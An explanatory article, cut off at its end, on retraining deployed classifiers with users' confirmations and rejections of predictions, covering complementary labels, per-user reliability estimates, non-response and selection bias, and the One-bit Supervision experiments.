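# Training a deployed classifier on noisy user feedback: confirmed predictions, rejected predictions and how to weight them

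## What "right" and "wrong" tell a classifier

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into two classes. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives other examples, including models that identify the language of a sentence or the species of a tree. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, which are inputs marked with the correct class, and then use it on inputs that have no labels. In many products, the user reacts to the prediction. Some reactions amount to "right" and others to "wrong", and developers can train the classifier further on both. A "right" reaction is more useful because it identifies the input's class, while a "wrong" reaction only rules out one class.

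### Class probabilities and cross-entropy

Most classifiers compute a score for each of K classes and convert the scores into K probabilities that add up to 1. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has an example with the classes cat, chicken and dog. For one image, the scores are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. This gives probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so the model predicts chicken.

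Training uses a loss, which measures how bad a prediction was. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the true class. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The loss approaches zero as p approaches 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, so a confident mistake has a much higher loss than a hesitant one. Training changes the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its scores) in small steps that lower the loss. When the true class is "chicken", each step pushes the chicken score up and the other two down. It pushes the cat score down about twice as hard as the dog score because the model gave "cat" about twice as much probability.

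An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. In Google's illustration, an epoch takes 20 steps with 1,000 examples and batches of 50. Training often runs for several epochs, and developers can change the training settings between them, for instance by giving one kind of example more weight in later epochs.

Training can also resume after the model is deployed. Developers gather new examples, train a new version and swap it in. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) describes retraining at regular intervals as the standard practice in industry, and points out that the old version keeps answering users until the new one is ready. Users therefore give feedback on the predictions of an older model than the one being trained.

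### One request and the record it leaves

*Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback* (Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. A user asks for "Bohemian Rhapsody" by Queen, and the assistant interprets the request and starts to play a song. If the user lets the music run, the developers can take this as a sign that the model was right. If the user interrupts and repeats the request, or makes a different one, they can take it as a sign that the model was wrong. This feedback is implicit, since the user only listens or interrupts. A product can also ask for explicit feedback, with a spoken question or a prompt on the screen.

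Suppose, as a simplification, that every song in the library is one class. Depending on what the assistant plays and how the user responds, the system then stores one of two records:

| | The user listens | The user interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Song the model predicted | "Bohemian Rhapsody" | "Radio Ga Ga" |
| Signal | confirmation | rejection |
| Stored with the request | "is 'Bohemian Rhapsody'" | "is not 'Radio Ga Ga'" |
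| Kind of label | ordinary label | complementary label |
| Classes still possible | 1 | K − 1 |

A confirmation signals that the predicted class is right, so developers can use that class as an ordinary label in the cross-entropy formula. A rejection signals that the predicted class is wrong. It provides a complementary label, which specifies a class the input does not belong to. Standard cross-entropy cannot use this label because the formula requires the probability of the true class, which the rejection does not identify.

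Confirmations and rejections can both be wrong. A user may confirm a different Queen song from the one they requested because they are content to hear it, or reject the right song because they have changed their mind. The complementary label from that rejection excludes the correct answer. *CAVA* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of individual complementary labels, explains that training on such a label pushes the model away from the true class.

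Such reactions are common enough to matter. Users repeated or rephrased a query in about 15% of the voice-assistant interactions covered in *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems* (2024).

### How far a rejection narrows the answer

The value of a rejection depends on the number of classes. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) observe in *Learning from Complementary Labels* that with two classes, "not class 1" means "class 2", so a complementary label is equivalent to an ordinary label. With K classes, "not class 1" leaves every class from 2 to K possible.

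The difference between a confirmation and a rejection can be measured with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If K classes are equally likely, the uncertainty about the right one is log₂ K bits. A correct confirmation removes all of it, while a correct rejection leaves K − 1 equally likely classes and log₂(K − 1) bits. With two classes, either response removes the full 1 bit. With twenty, a confirmation removes 4.32 bits and a rejection only 0.07. Ishida and colleagues use a simpler rule and count one ordinary label as equivalent to K − 1 complementary ones. For twenty classes that is nineteen, the number of different exclusions needed to identify the class of one input.

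Assuming that all classes are equally likely makes rejections look less informative than they are in practice, because a trained model already gives some classes higher probabilities than others. If a user rejects "chicken" for the image with probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, the probabilities become 0.68 for cat and 0.32 for dog. The uncertainty drops only from 1.17 bits to 0.91, but the most likely class changes from chicken to cat. How much this helps depends on how reliable the model's probabilities are for its second and third choices.

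Experiments show the same dependence on the number of classes. Ishida and colleagues trained simple classifiers on images of handwritten digits using only complementary labels, each naming a wrong class drawn at random. Accuracy was about 95% with three digits to tell apart, but fell to between 56% and 59%, depending on the loss, with all ten. Weaker labels may explain only part of the drop, because ten digits are harder to tell apart than three whatever the labels. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this type typically reach only 5% to 7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, even when every complementary label is correct and all wrong classes are equally likely to appear.

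Sharma and colleagues studied a case closer to the voice assistant, because their complementary labels come from rejected predictions and their classifier also learns from confirmations. They trained one classifier to sort phrases from film reviews into two sentiment classes and another to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics. With simulated, error-free feedback, the two-class model finished about half a percentage point below a model trained with true labels for every example, while the twenty-class model finished seven points below its fully labelled equivalent. They attribute the larger gap to the smaller amount of information in each rejection.

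### Why firms want this feedback

The simplest reason to train on right-or-wrong feedback is the cost of full labels. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026), a review of methods for training on imperfect labels, notes that large, accurate labelled datasets are often too costly or impractical to obtain. Choosing the right class from a long list is slow, and ruling one out can be much easier. Mai and colleagues give the example of a tomato, which a person may find easier to rule out as an animal than to classify as a vegetable or a fruit. Feedback from a product's users is cheaper still, because nobody has to be hired to give it.

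Labels also go out of date. A fraud pattern may change overnight, or users' preferences may shift over several weeks, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Specialists call this concept drift, and use the broader term data drift for changes in the incoming data. Dasari simulated such shifts for models that stayed frozen between retrainings, and found that the choice of when to retrain changed accuracy after the shift by 15 to 55 percentage points. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a balance between the cost of retraining and the cost of an outdated model's mistakes. Dasari's simulation, however, supplies the true label right after each prediction, which a voice assistant does not receive. User feedback can partly replace these labels. Sharma and colleagues point out that new inputs come with new reactions, so the training data can follow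 the drift.

Privacy is another reason to train on user feedback, because a firm that cannot or will not copy what people say and type to its own servers cannot pay annotators to label it. Federated learning trains a shared model under this restriction. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes the original method, developed at Google. A server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains its copy on the data it holds and returns the result. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to devices with more examples, and starts the next round. The raw data never leave the devices. Google has used the method for next-word prediction on Android, and Apple built a similar system for Siri. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues,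 2026) describes a newer Google system in which phones upload their data in encrypted form, and only secure server hardware running publicly listed programs can decrypt them.

Federated learning makes users' data available for training but does not label it. McMahan and colleagues considered the method ideal for tasks where labels follow naturally from what users do. On a phone keyboard, for example, the next word a person types is the label for the model's guess. Many classification tasks have no equivalent, and Sharma and colleagues note that most earlier research avoided this difficulty by splitting already labeled datasets across simulated devices. They instead used users' confirmations and rejections of the model's predictions.

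### From crowdworkers to users

Ishida and colleagues introduced learning from complementary labels in 2017, with paid crowdworkers in mind. They suggested picking a class at random and asking a worker whether the input belongs to it, instead of showing the worker the whole list of classes. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary one. In 2022, Sharma and colleagues applied this idea to user feedback. Their users take the place of the workers and judge the deployed model's prediction instead of a randomly chosen class.

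That substitution changes the mix of answers. With twenty equally common classes and one picked at random, a careful worker would say "yes" one time in twenty. Sharma and colleagues trained their first model for the twenty newsgroup topics on 1% of the labelled data, and it was right 59% of the time, so a careful user would confirm about three predictions in five. Most of the feedback would then be ordinary labels, and the rejections would fall on the inputs that the model gets wrong.

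Putting the scheme into practice involves these steps:

1. Train a first classifier, the seed model, on a small labelled set and put it into use. From then on it is the deployed model, whose predictions users react to.
2. Store each input with the prediction and the user's reaction, and estimate how often users react wrongly.
3. Compute a positive loss from the confirmations, with ordinary cross-entropy, and a negative loss from the rejections, with a formula suited to complementary labels.
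4. Combine the two losses, choosing how much weight each receives and whether the weights stay fixed or change from epoch to epoch.
5. Limit the damage from users whose feedback is careless or hostile.
6. Retrain the classifier, and check it against a small number of true labels before it replaces the old version.

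## Collecting feedback and measuring how often it is wrong

Developers of a deployed classifier have to decide which user actions count as confirmations and which as rejections. They also need a separate error rate for each, because the two kinds of error affect the training data differently. A false confirmation (a user marks a wrong prediction as right) attaches the wrong class to an input, while a false rejection (a user marks a correct prediction as wrong) rules out the correct class.

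### Explicit and implicit signals

Liu, Guo and colleagues describe in *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* how Amazon's Alexa collects explicit and implicit feedback. Users give explicit feedback unprompted, such as "No, not that song", or in answer to a question from Alexa, such as "Did I play what you wanted?" They give implicit feedback by interrupting a song, letting it play, rephrasing a request or turning up the volume. When Alexa's response was unsatisfactory, about 93% of the feedback was implicit, 4.5% was answers to Alexa's questions and 2.5% was unprompted remarks.

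Explicit feedback is easy to interpret, but few people give it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google and found that the 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People with a strong opinion of a product, good or bad, press a feedback button more often than people with a neutral one, according to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025). Asking users directly brings in some who would not have pressed the button but annoys others, which introduces a different bias. Alexa asks whether it got a request right when its confidence is low, so the answers come mostly from difficult requests.

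Implicit feedback is more plentiful and harder to interpret. A second request that resembles the first may be a rephrasing or something new. For example, "set volume to 3" and "set volume to 6" are nearly identical but ask for different things. In *Leveraging User Paraphrasing Behavior In Dialog Systems To Automatically Collect Annotations*, Falke, Boese and colleagues (2020) trained one model to recognise rephrasings and another to recognise failed responses. The second model uses the request, the assistant's interpretation and confidence, and status codes from the software that tried to carry out the request, but not the user's reaction.

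In English, which the assistant had supported for five years, 76.9% of the responses this model flagged had failed, and it caught 55.2% of all failures. In Hindi, which the assistant had supported for six months, the figures were 92.0% and 81.6%. The researchers suggest that the failures that are easiest to detect get fixed first. If so, this signal gets weaker as a product improves.

Alexa's developers use a model that classifies each response as satisfactory or not, based on the request and the exchanges around it. In a check on 20,000 requests, the model estimated that a new feature had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 19.8%, while human annotators estimated 17.1%. These estimates are close, but they are averages, in which mistakes in opposite directions on individual requests can cancel out. All of those mistakes would still affect a classifier trained on the requests.

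Chatbots do not choose from a fixed list of classes, but their logs show how people react when nobody asks for feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 17% were negative about the previous response, 1% were positive and the rest were neutral. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in roughly nine out of ten follow-up messages. The small sample and the decision to count requests for more information as negative feedback may explain much of the gap. The amount of implicit feedback in a log therefore depends heavily on what developers count as feedback. Automatic detection adds further errors, as a language model found only 36% of the messages that Liu, Zhang and Choi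 had marked as feedback in fully labelled conversations.

Even a correctly interpreted reaction shows what the user thought of the response, which may differ from whether the response was correct. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or satisfied with a subtly wrong one. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining when a chatbot had rightly refused one.

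Such errors can do harm even when they are rare. Peng and colleagues trained a model to score chatbot responses, using a dataset of 186,000 examples in which they had corrected about 572 unjustified complaints. Without the correction, the model's accuracy on prompts where refusal was the better response fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The complaints were about 0.3% of the data, but they all pushed the model in the same direction.

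### Two probabilities for each user

Sharma and colleagues describe a user's reliability with two probabilities, γ (gamma) and δ (delta):

- γ = P(confirmation | the prediction is correct)
- δ = P(rejection | the prediction is incorrect)

A perfectly reliable user has γ = 1 and δ = 1. Someone who approves everything has γ = 1 and δ = 0, and someone who rejects everything has γ = 0 and δ = 1. A hostile user who always gives the wrong answer has γ = 0 and δ = 0. The model makes the simplifying assumption that a user is equally likely to catch every wrong prediction. In practice, a person is more likely to accept "motorcycles" than "baseball" as the topic of a post about cars.

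To estimate γ and δ, developers need a gold-labelled sample, meaning a set of predictions for which they know the true class. They show these predictions to a user and count the answers:

| | Confirms | Rejects | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | n₁ | n₃ | n₅ |
| Prediction incorrect | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ |

The estimates are

γ̂ = n₁ / (n₁ + n₃ + n₅)

δ̂ = n₄ / (n₂ + n₄ + n₆)

γ̂ is the share of correct predictions that the user confirmed, and δ̂ is the share of incorrect predictions that the user rejected. Sharma and colleagues derive both as maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed answers most probable.

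An "I don't know" answer lowers the estimates because it counts in the denominator but not in the numerator. Suppose a worker judges 40 predictions, of which 24 are correct. The worker confirms 19 of the 24, rejects 3 and is unsure about 2, so γ̂ is 19/24, or 0.79. Of the 16 incorrect predictions, the worker rejects 9, confirms 5 and is unsure about 2, so δ̂ is 9/16, or 0.56. Leaving out the unsure answers would raise the estimates to 0.86 and 0.64.

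This choice matters when developers use the estimates to simulate feedback. Sharma and colleagues' simulation has no "I don't know" option, so every correct prediction that a user does not confirm becomes a rejection. The imaginary worker above rejected 12.5% of correct predictions but would reject 21% in the simulation. Simulating feedback this way makes it noisier than the original answers, by an amount that depends on how often people were unsure.

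### The Mechanical Turk pilot

Sharma and colleagues measured γ and δ in a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used the newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) and film-review phrases (SST-2) described earlier. For each dataset, they sampled 2,000 of the seed model's predictions on examples outside its training set, split them into batches of 40 or 50, and gave each batch to a different worker.

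For 20 Newsgroups, workers were instructed to imagine that they had told a machine to assign an email to a topic. In one example, the email was a question about whether the program Mathcad would run without a swap file on a computer with 16MB of memory, and the machine predicted "pc hardware". Workers could answer "Accurate", "Inaccurate" or "Don't know". The page repeated the twenty topics at regular intervals and included an instruction to look for the most precise one.

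On average, 33.9% of the feedback was wrong for 20 Newsgroups and 27.13% for SST-2. Workers were about equally good at recognising correct predictions in both tasks, with an average γ of 0.79 for 20 Newsgroups and 0.76 for SST-2. The main difference was in catching mistakes, where the average δ was 0.70 for SST-2 but 0.55 for 20 Newsgroups, little better than chance. Sharma and colleagues attribute the higher error on 20 Newsgroups to the number of topics and the overlap between some of them, such as "autos" and "motorcycles".

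Workers differed widely, which the averages don't show. Many had high values of both γ and δ, especially on SST-2. Some confirmed almost everything, with γ near 1 and δ near 0, and others rejected almost everything. None had very low values of both, which would have suggested deliberate sabotage. The estimates for 20 Newsgroups were more spread out than those for SST-2.

Some of this spread is probably chance. A worker who judges 40 predictions from a model that is right 59% of the time sees only about 16 wrong ones, which gives δ̂ a standard error of about 0.12. A worker with a true δ of 0.55 could therefore easily score 0.43 or 0.67. Chance is much less likely to explain the workers who approved nearly everything. The practical difficulty remains, because a product's developers will rarely have even 16 gold-labelled mistakes for each user.

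### How many confirmations and rejections are false

γ and δ describe how users respond to correct and incorrect predictions. Developers need the reverse: given a confirmation or a rejection, how likely is it to be false? The answer also depends on the accuracy of the deployed model. Sharma and colleagues do not report these shares, but they can be calculated from the average γ and δ and the accuracy of the seed models, which was 59.14% for 20 Newsgroups and 77.37% for SST-2.

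For 20 Newsgroups, about 591 of every 1,000 predictions are correct and 409 are wrong. Users confirm 79% of the correct ones, which gives 467 true confirmations, and reject the other 124. They reject 55% of the wrong ones, which gives 225 true rejections, and confirm the other 184. In total there are 651 confirmations, of which 184 are false, and 349 rejections, of which 124 are false. The same steps give the figures for SST-2:

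| Per 1,000 predictions | 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| True confirmations | 467 | 588 |
| False confirmations | 184 | 68 |
| **Share of confirmations that are false** | **28%** | **10%** |
| True rejections | 225 | 158 |
| False rejections | 124 | 186 |
| **Share of rejections that are false** | **36%** | **54%** |

More than a quarter of the confirmations for 20 Newsgroups would train the model on the wrong topic, though they are still better than its unchecked predictions, of which 41% are wrong. The rejections are worse, because 36% of them exclude the correct topic, compared with 5% if developers excluded one of the twenty topics at random. The rate is higher than chance because a rejection always excludes the topic that the model ranked most likely.

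The SST-2 column shows that an easier task does not guarantee more reliable rejections. Users caught a larger share of the mistakes there, but the model made fewer mistakes. With 774 correct predictions per 1,000 and only 226 wrong ones, the 24% of correct predictions that users failed to confirm outnumber the mistakes they caught. Whenever a model improves and its users stay equally careless, a smaller share of confirmations and a larger share of rejections are wrong.

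These shares are approximate because they treat every "I don't know" as wrong feedback, as the simulation does, and apply average values of γ and δ to all users. They imply overall error rates of 31% and 25%, slightly below the 33.9% and 27.13% that Sharma and colleagues observed, possibly because workers saw different mixtures of correct and wrong predictions.

### When feedback carries no information

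If a is the model's accuracy, the probability that a confirmed prediction is correct is

P(correct | confirmed) = aγ / (aγ + (1 − a)(1 − δ))

For 20 Newsgroups, a prediction has a 59% chance of being correct before feedback and a 72% chance after a user confirms it. The chance rises because users confirm correct predictions (with probability γ) more often than incorrect ones (with probability 1 − δ). In the pilot, the difference between these rates, γ + δ − 1, was 0.34 for 20 Newsgroups (0.79 minus 0.45) and 0.46 for SST-2 (0.76 minus 0.30).

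When γ + δ = 1, users are as likely to confirm an incorrect prediction as a correct one. The formula then reduces to a, the accuracy that the developers started with, so neither a confirmation nor a rejection changes the probability that the prediction is right. This is true of a user who answers by tossing a coin (γ = δ = 0.5), one who approves everything, and one who approves 90% of predictions without looking at them. Sharma and colleagues simulated the coin-toss case, and training on that feedback left their classifiers almost exactly as accurate as before. When γ + δ is below 1, feedback is informative again, but a rejection raises the probability that the prediction was correct and a confirmation lowers it.

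Feedback can have a low overall error rate and still be worthless. If a model is right 90% of the time and a user approves 90% of its predictions at random, the user's feedback is wrong only 18% of the time. That is lower than the average in either half of the pilot, but the feedback carries no information about which predictions are correct. Developers therefore need to estimate γ and δ separately, which requires a gold-labelled sample with enough wrong predictions in it.

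### Users who do not respond

In the γ–δ model, users either confirm or reject every prediction. Real users often do nothing, and developers have to decide how to interpret that. In the "Bohemian Rhapsody" example, letting the song play counted as confirmation. Falke and colleagues mention earlier work on music requests that used a similar rule, treating a song as accepted if it played for more than 30 seconds. However, a song may also keep playing because the user has left the room.

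Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, studied this problem at the bank J.P. Morgan. In their setting, a classifier labels items such as emails, and users who notice a mistake can supply the right label, which is more informative than a rejection. Anyone who does not respond appears to agree with the classifier. Lockhart and colleagues give each user a busyness probability, ε, which is the chance that the user is too busy to look and the system records the classifier's label as theirs. Otherwise, the user gives their own opinion, which may be wrong.

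SURF estimates busyness by comparing the answers of several users who saw the same item. It extends the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a method from 1979 for combining the answers of unreliable labellers, and it works in a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the true label of each item. As a first estimate of each user's busyness, take the share of items on which the user agreed with the classifier.
2. Estimate how often each user mistakes one class for another, allowing for the chance that an apparent agreement was only silence. Treat the classifier as one more user.
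3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Re-estimate each user's busyness from the new probabilities, and repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

Step 4 relies on the fact that silence is stronger evidence that the user was busy when the classifier is probably wrong. If p is the current probability that the classifier's label is right, the user appears to agree with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Suppose a user is busy half the time (ε = 0.5). If p is 0.9, an attentive user would probably have stayed silent too, so silence raises the probability that this user was busy only from 50% to 53%. If p is 0.1, an attentive user would probably have objected, so silence raises it to 91%.

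Lockhart and colleagues tested SURF on images of handwritten digits, using 15 simulated users and a simulated classifier. In each run, they tried to recover the true labels of 1,000 images. In one of the hardest settings, all 15 users received every image, but each was busy 60% of the time. The classifier was wrong 75% of the time, and users were wrong 25% of the time when they responded. A majority vote recovered 29.6% of the labels, barely more than the classifier's 25%, because an average of nine users were silent and the vote counted silence as agreement with the classifier. SURF recovered 91.8%. In another setting, five users received each image, users were busy 40% of the time, and the classifier was wrong 50% of the time and users 25%. There, SURF recovered 96.8% of the labels and the original Dawid–Skene algorithm recovered 67.1%.

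SURF did worse when the users were inaccurate and the classifier was accurate. In one setting, 15 users saw each image, none of them were busy, and the error rates were 75% for users and 25% for the classifier. SURF recovered only 57.6% of the labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered all of them. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that SURF had incorrectly estimated how busy the users were.

The experimental setup favours SURF because the simulated users behave as its model assumes and are all equally busy. A voice assistant faces a larger obstacle, because SURF needs several people to react to the same item. A request for a song usually comes from one person, so there are no other people's answers to compare with that person's silence.

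Combining Lockhart and colleagues' idea of busyness with the γ–δ model shows the effect of counting silence as confirmation. If a user is busy, and therefore silent, a fraction ε of the time, their γ becomes ε + (1 − ε)γ and their δ becomes (1 − ε)δ. The difference between the confirmation rates for correct and wrong predictions shrinks from γ + δ − 1 to (1 − ε)(γ + δ − 1). With the averages for 20 Newsgroups and users who are busy 60% of the time, this difference falls from 0.34 to 0.14, and the share of confirmations that are false rises from 28% to 37%. The share of rejections that are false stays at 36%, because busy users withhold true and false rejections alike, but the number of rejections per 1,000 predictions drops from 349 to 140.

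### Users who respond only when something goes wrong

In SURF, how busy users are doesn't depend on whether they like the prediction, but real users are more likely to respond when they are unhappy. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated this with about 10,000 chatbot responses, of which 62% were good. Between 2% and 12% of satisfied users gave feedback, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to do so. Every rating was accurate, but only 26% were positive, so even reliable feedback can badly misrepresent how often a model is right.

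Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, also cite a real chatbot for which the feedback implied a quality of 34%, while a statistical correction gave 83%. This is weaker evidence because the figures come from an earlier document that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% is itself an estimate. The same document gives typical feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% of interactions, consistent with the 0.6% of turns that Nam and colleagues measured at Google.

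Uneven response rates affect training mainly by changing the balance between confirmations and rejections. Suppose that users in the 20 Newsgroups example are 2.5 times as likely to respond when they believe a prediction is wrong, a typical ratio according to Morandi and Viswanathan. The share of each signal that is false stays the same, at 28% and 36%, because true and false confirmations become scarcer in the same proportion. But rejections rise from 35% of the feedback to 57%. A training method tuned on users who answer every question would then receive a very different mix of feedback from the one it was designed for.

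Selective responding also changes the estimates of γ and δ from a gold-labelled sample. Among the predictions that drew a response in this example, γ would appear to be 0.60 instead of 0.79, and δ 0.75 instead of 0.55. Developers should therefore estimate both from feedback collected through the same buttons, prompts or interruptions that will supply the training data.

### Paid workers and real users

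The Mechanical Turk workers differed from a product's users in several ways, which don't all affect the results in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues recruited only people with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more. This excluded most careless or hostile participants, whom a public product cannot turn away. Workers were also told in the instructions that their payment, $7 for a task that took 30 minutes on average, depended on answering every question. They judged 40 predictions in a row, which very few users of a real product would do.

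Real users know what they wanted, whereas the workers in the pilot had to guess the intended topic of emails written by strangers. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe the same difficulty for Alexa's professional annotators. If someone asks for "Fearless", an annotator may not know whether they mean the song by Pink Floyd or the one by Taylor Swift. Real users could therefore have a higher δ than the workers, at least when a mistake is obvious and they care about it. But they also respond for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as changing their mind about a song.

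The pilot's averages are therefore a reasonable starting point for simulations but a poor substitute for measurements from the product. In a working assistant, Falke and colleagues' failure detector caught 55.2% of failures in English, which corresponds to a δ of 0.55, and 23% of its alarms were false. This δ matches the pilot's value for 20 Newsgroups by coincidence, since the detector relied on status codes and confidence scores instead of users' judgements.

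To measure γ and δ in a product, developers need annotators to look at real requests, and privacy rules may limit them to requests from users who have consented. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that these users may not be representative. The estimates would then describe only those users, even though the classifier learns from everyone.

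## Why confirmed predictions alone are not enough

The simplest way to use right-or-wrong feedback is to treat each confirmed prediction as an ordinary label, discard the rejections and retrain. This requires only standard cross-entropy, and Sharma and colleagues tried it in their experiments. Its weakness is that confirmations come mostly from inputs the deployed model already handles well.

### Confirmation as a filter on self-training

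Self-training is an older method that uses no feedback. *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2020) summarises the usual version, in which developers run a model on unlabelled inputs, treat the most probable class for each as its true label, and train a new model on these "pseudo-labels". The new model therefore learns from all of the old model's mistakes.

Keeping only the confirmed predictions filters out some of the model's mistakes. For 20 Newsgroups, the pilot's averages imply 28% wrong labels instead of 41%. But even if users never err, the filter cannot supply the right label for an input the model got wrong.

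Even a correct confirmation may change the model little. Training with cross-entropy raises the score of the labelled class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. A confirmed prediction with p = 0.95 raises the score only a tenth as much as one with p = 0.5.

Information theory gives a similar picture. Marchesoni-Acland, Kherroubi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal and Efficient Binary Questioning for Human-in-the-Loop Annotation*, use entropy to calculate how many yes/no questions a set of labels requires. By the same formula, if a prediction has a probability p of being right, a reliable user's reaction to it provides on average

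−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

about whether it is right. This is 1 bit for p = 0.5 but only 0.29 bits for p = 0.95. Three-quarters of those 0.29 bits come from the 5% of cases in which the user rejects the prediction, and a method that uses only confirmations throws them away.

### What the confirmed examples leave out

Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and the model correctly classifies 90% of A but only 30% of B. Out of 1,000 inputs, reliable users confirm 450 examples of A and 150 of B. The confirmed data are then 75% A, so a classifier trained on them learns that A is three times as common as B. In general, a class's share of the confirmed data is its true share times the model's accuracy on that class, divided by the model's overall accuracy.

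Developers who know the true proportions could correct this by giving each example of B three times the weight, but the 350 examples of B that the model misclassified would still be missing. The remaining 150 are those the model already classified correctly, and they may have little in common with the missing ones.

A class that the model never predicts correctly gets no confirmations. If a newsgroup classifier labels every motorcycle post "autos", reliable users reject all those predictions, and "motorcycles" never appears in the new training data. Training on each confirmed post about cars also raises the "autos" score and lowers the "motorcycles" score. Careless users make this worse by confirming "autos" for some motorcycle posts. The original labelled set still contains correct examples of the missing class, but confirmed predictions soon outnumber them.

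### The One-bit Supervision experiments

Hu and colleagues measured how much these omissions matter. They wanted to make paid annotation cheaper, but their protocol closely resembles feedback on a deployed model. A model guesses an image's class, and a person answers yes or no. Each image gets only one guess, so after a "no" its true class remains unknown.

In a small trial, three people checked 100 guesses on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They took 2.72 seconds per image, compared with about a minute to choose the right class from the full list, and were right 92.3% of the time. In the main experiments, the datasets' own labels supplied the answers, so the feedback contained no errors. Training went through these stages:

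1. Train a first model on a small labelled set, together with the unlabelled images.
2. Have it guess the classes of a random portion of the unlabelled images.
3. Add the confirmed guesses to the labelled set, and record the excluded class for each rejected one.
4. Retrain the model, have it guess the classes of the remaining images, and train the final version on all the answers.

To make the comparison fair, Hu and colleagues gave each method the same budget in bits. An ordinary label for one of 100 classes counts as log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and a yes/no answer counts as one bit. For CIFAR-100, 10,000 ordinary labels use 66,400 bits, and 3,000 labels plus 47,000 answers use 66,900. If anything, this favours ordinary labels, because a yes/no question about a single class usually yields less than one bit. Ordinary labels also take longer to collect per bit. At the speeds above, the ImageNet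 budget would take about 2,130 hours with ordinary labels alone and 1,240 hours with the mixture.

| | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Ordinary labels only** | | | |
| Labels | 10,000 | 10,000 | 128,000 |
| Accuracy | 69.76% | 41.06% | 58.16% |
| **Labels plus yes/no answers** | | | |
| Labels | 3,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Yes/no answers | 47,000 | 47,000 | 977,000 |
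| Confirmed guesses | 25,300 | 12,200 | 475,000 |
| Accuracy, confirmations only | 69.39% | 39.68% | 55.64% |
| Accuracy, confirmations and rejections | 73.76% | 45.54% | 60.40% |

On CIFAR-100, the model trained on confirmations had 28,300 correct labels and still did slightly worse than the one with 10,000. On ImageNet, it had almost four times as many labels as the other model and scored 2.5 points lower. Hu and colleagues explain that the confirmed images were mostly easy ones, which the model had already learned to classify. Confirmations did raise accuracy on CIFAR-100 from the first model's 51.47% to 69.39%, but each one helped much less than an ordinary label for a randomly chosen image.

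Using the rejections as well added 4.37 points on CIFAR-100, 5.86 on Mini-ImageNet and 4.76 on ImageNet, which was enough to outperform ordinary labels on all three. The technique, negative label suppression, builds on an earlier method, Mean Teacher, which uses two copies of a model. The "student" learns from labelled images in the usual way. The "teacher" is a running average of the student's recent parameters, and a second loss penalises the student when its predictions differ from the teacher's on any image, labelled or not.

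When a user rejects a guess, the developers set the teacher's score for that class to a large negative number before applying softmax. This lowers the teacher's probability for that class to almost zero and raises its probabilities for the other classes, as in the earlier example where the user rejected "chicken". The developers then train the student towards the teacher's new probabilities.

Hu and colleagues suggest that excluding just one class in 100, or even one in 1,000, helps so much because it keeps the teacher and student from settling on the same wrong answer. The excluded class is the one to which the model gave the highest probability, so removing it changes the prediction. The comparison isolates the effect of this exclusion well, because the confirmations-only version still used the rejected images as unlabelled data and lacked only the information about which class was wrong.

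A further test shows that collecting more confirmations is not always the best goal. Hu and colleagues varied which images the CIFAR-100 model guessed, while continuing to use both kinds of answer:

| Images chosen for guessing | Confirmed guesses | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25,300 | 73.76% |
| Most confident predictions | 30,900 | 74.23% |
| Least confident predictions | 18,000 | 74.96% |

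Asking users about the least confident predictions yielded the fewest confirmations but produced the best model. On Mini-ImageNet, where the model was much weaker, doing the same lowered accuracy from 45.54% to 42.57%. Asking mainly about uncertain predictions, as Alexa does, may therefore work better for a good model than for a poor one.

### If chance chose the class

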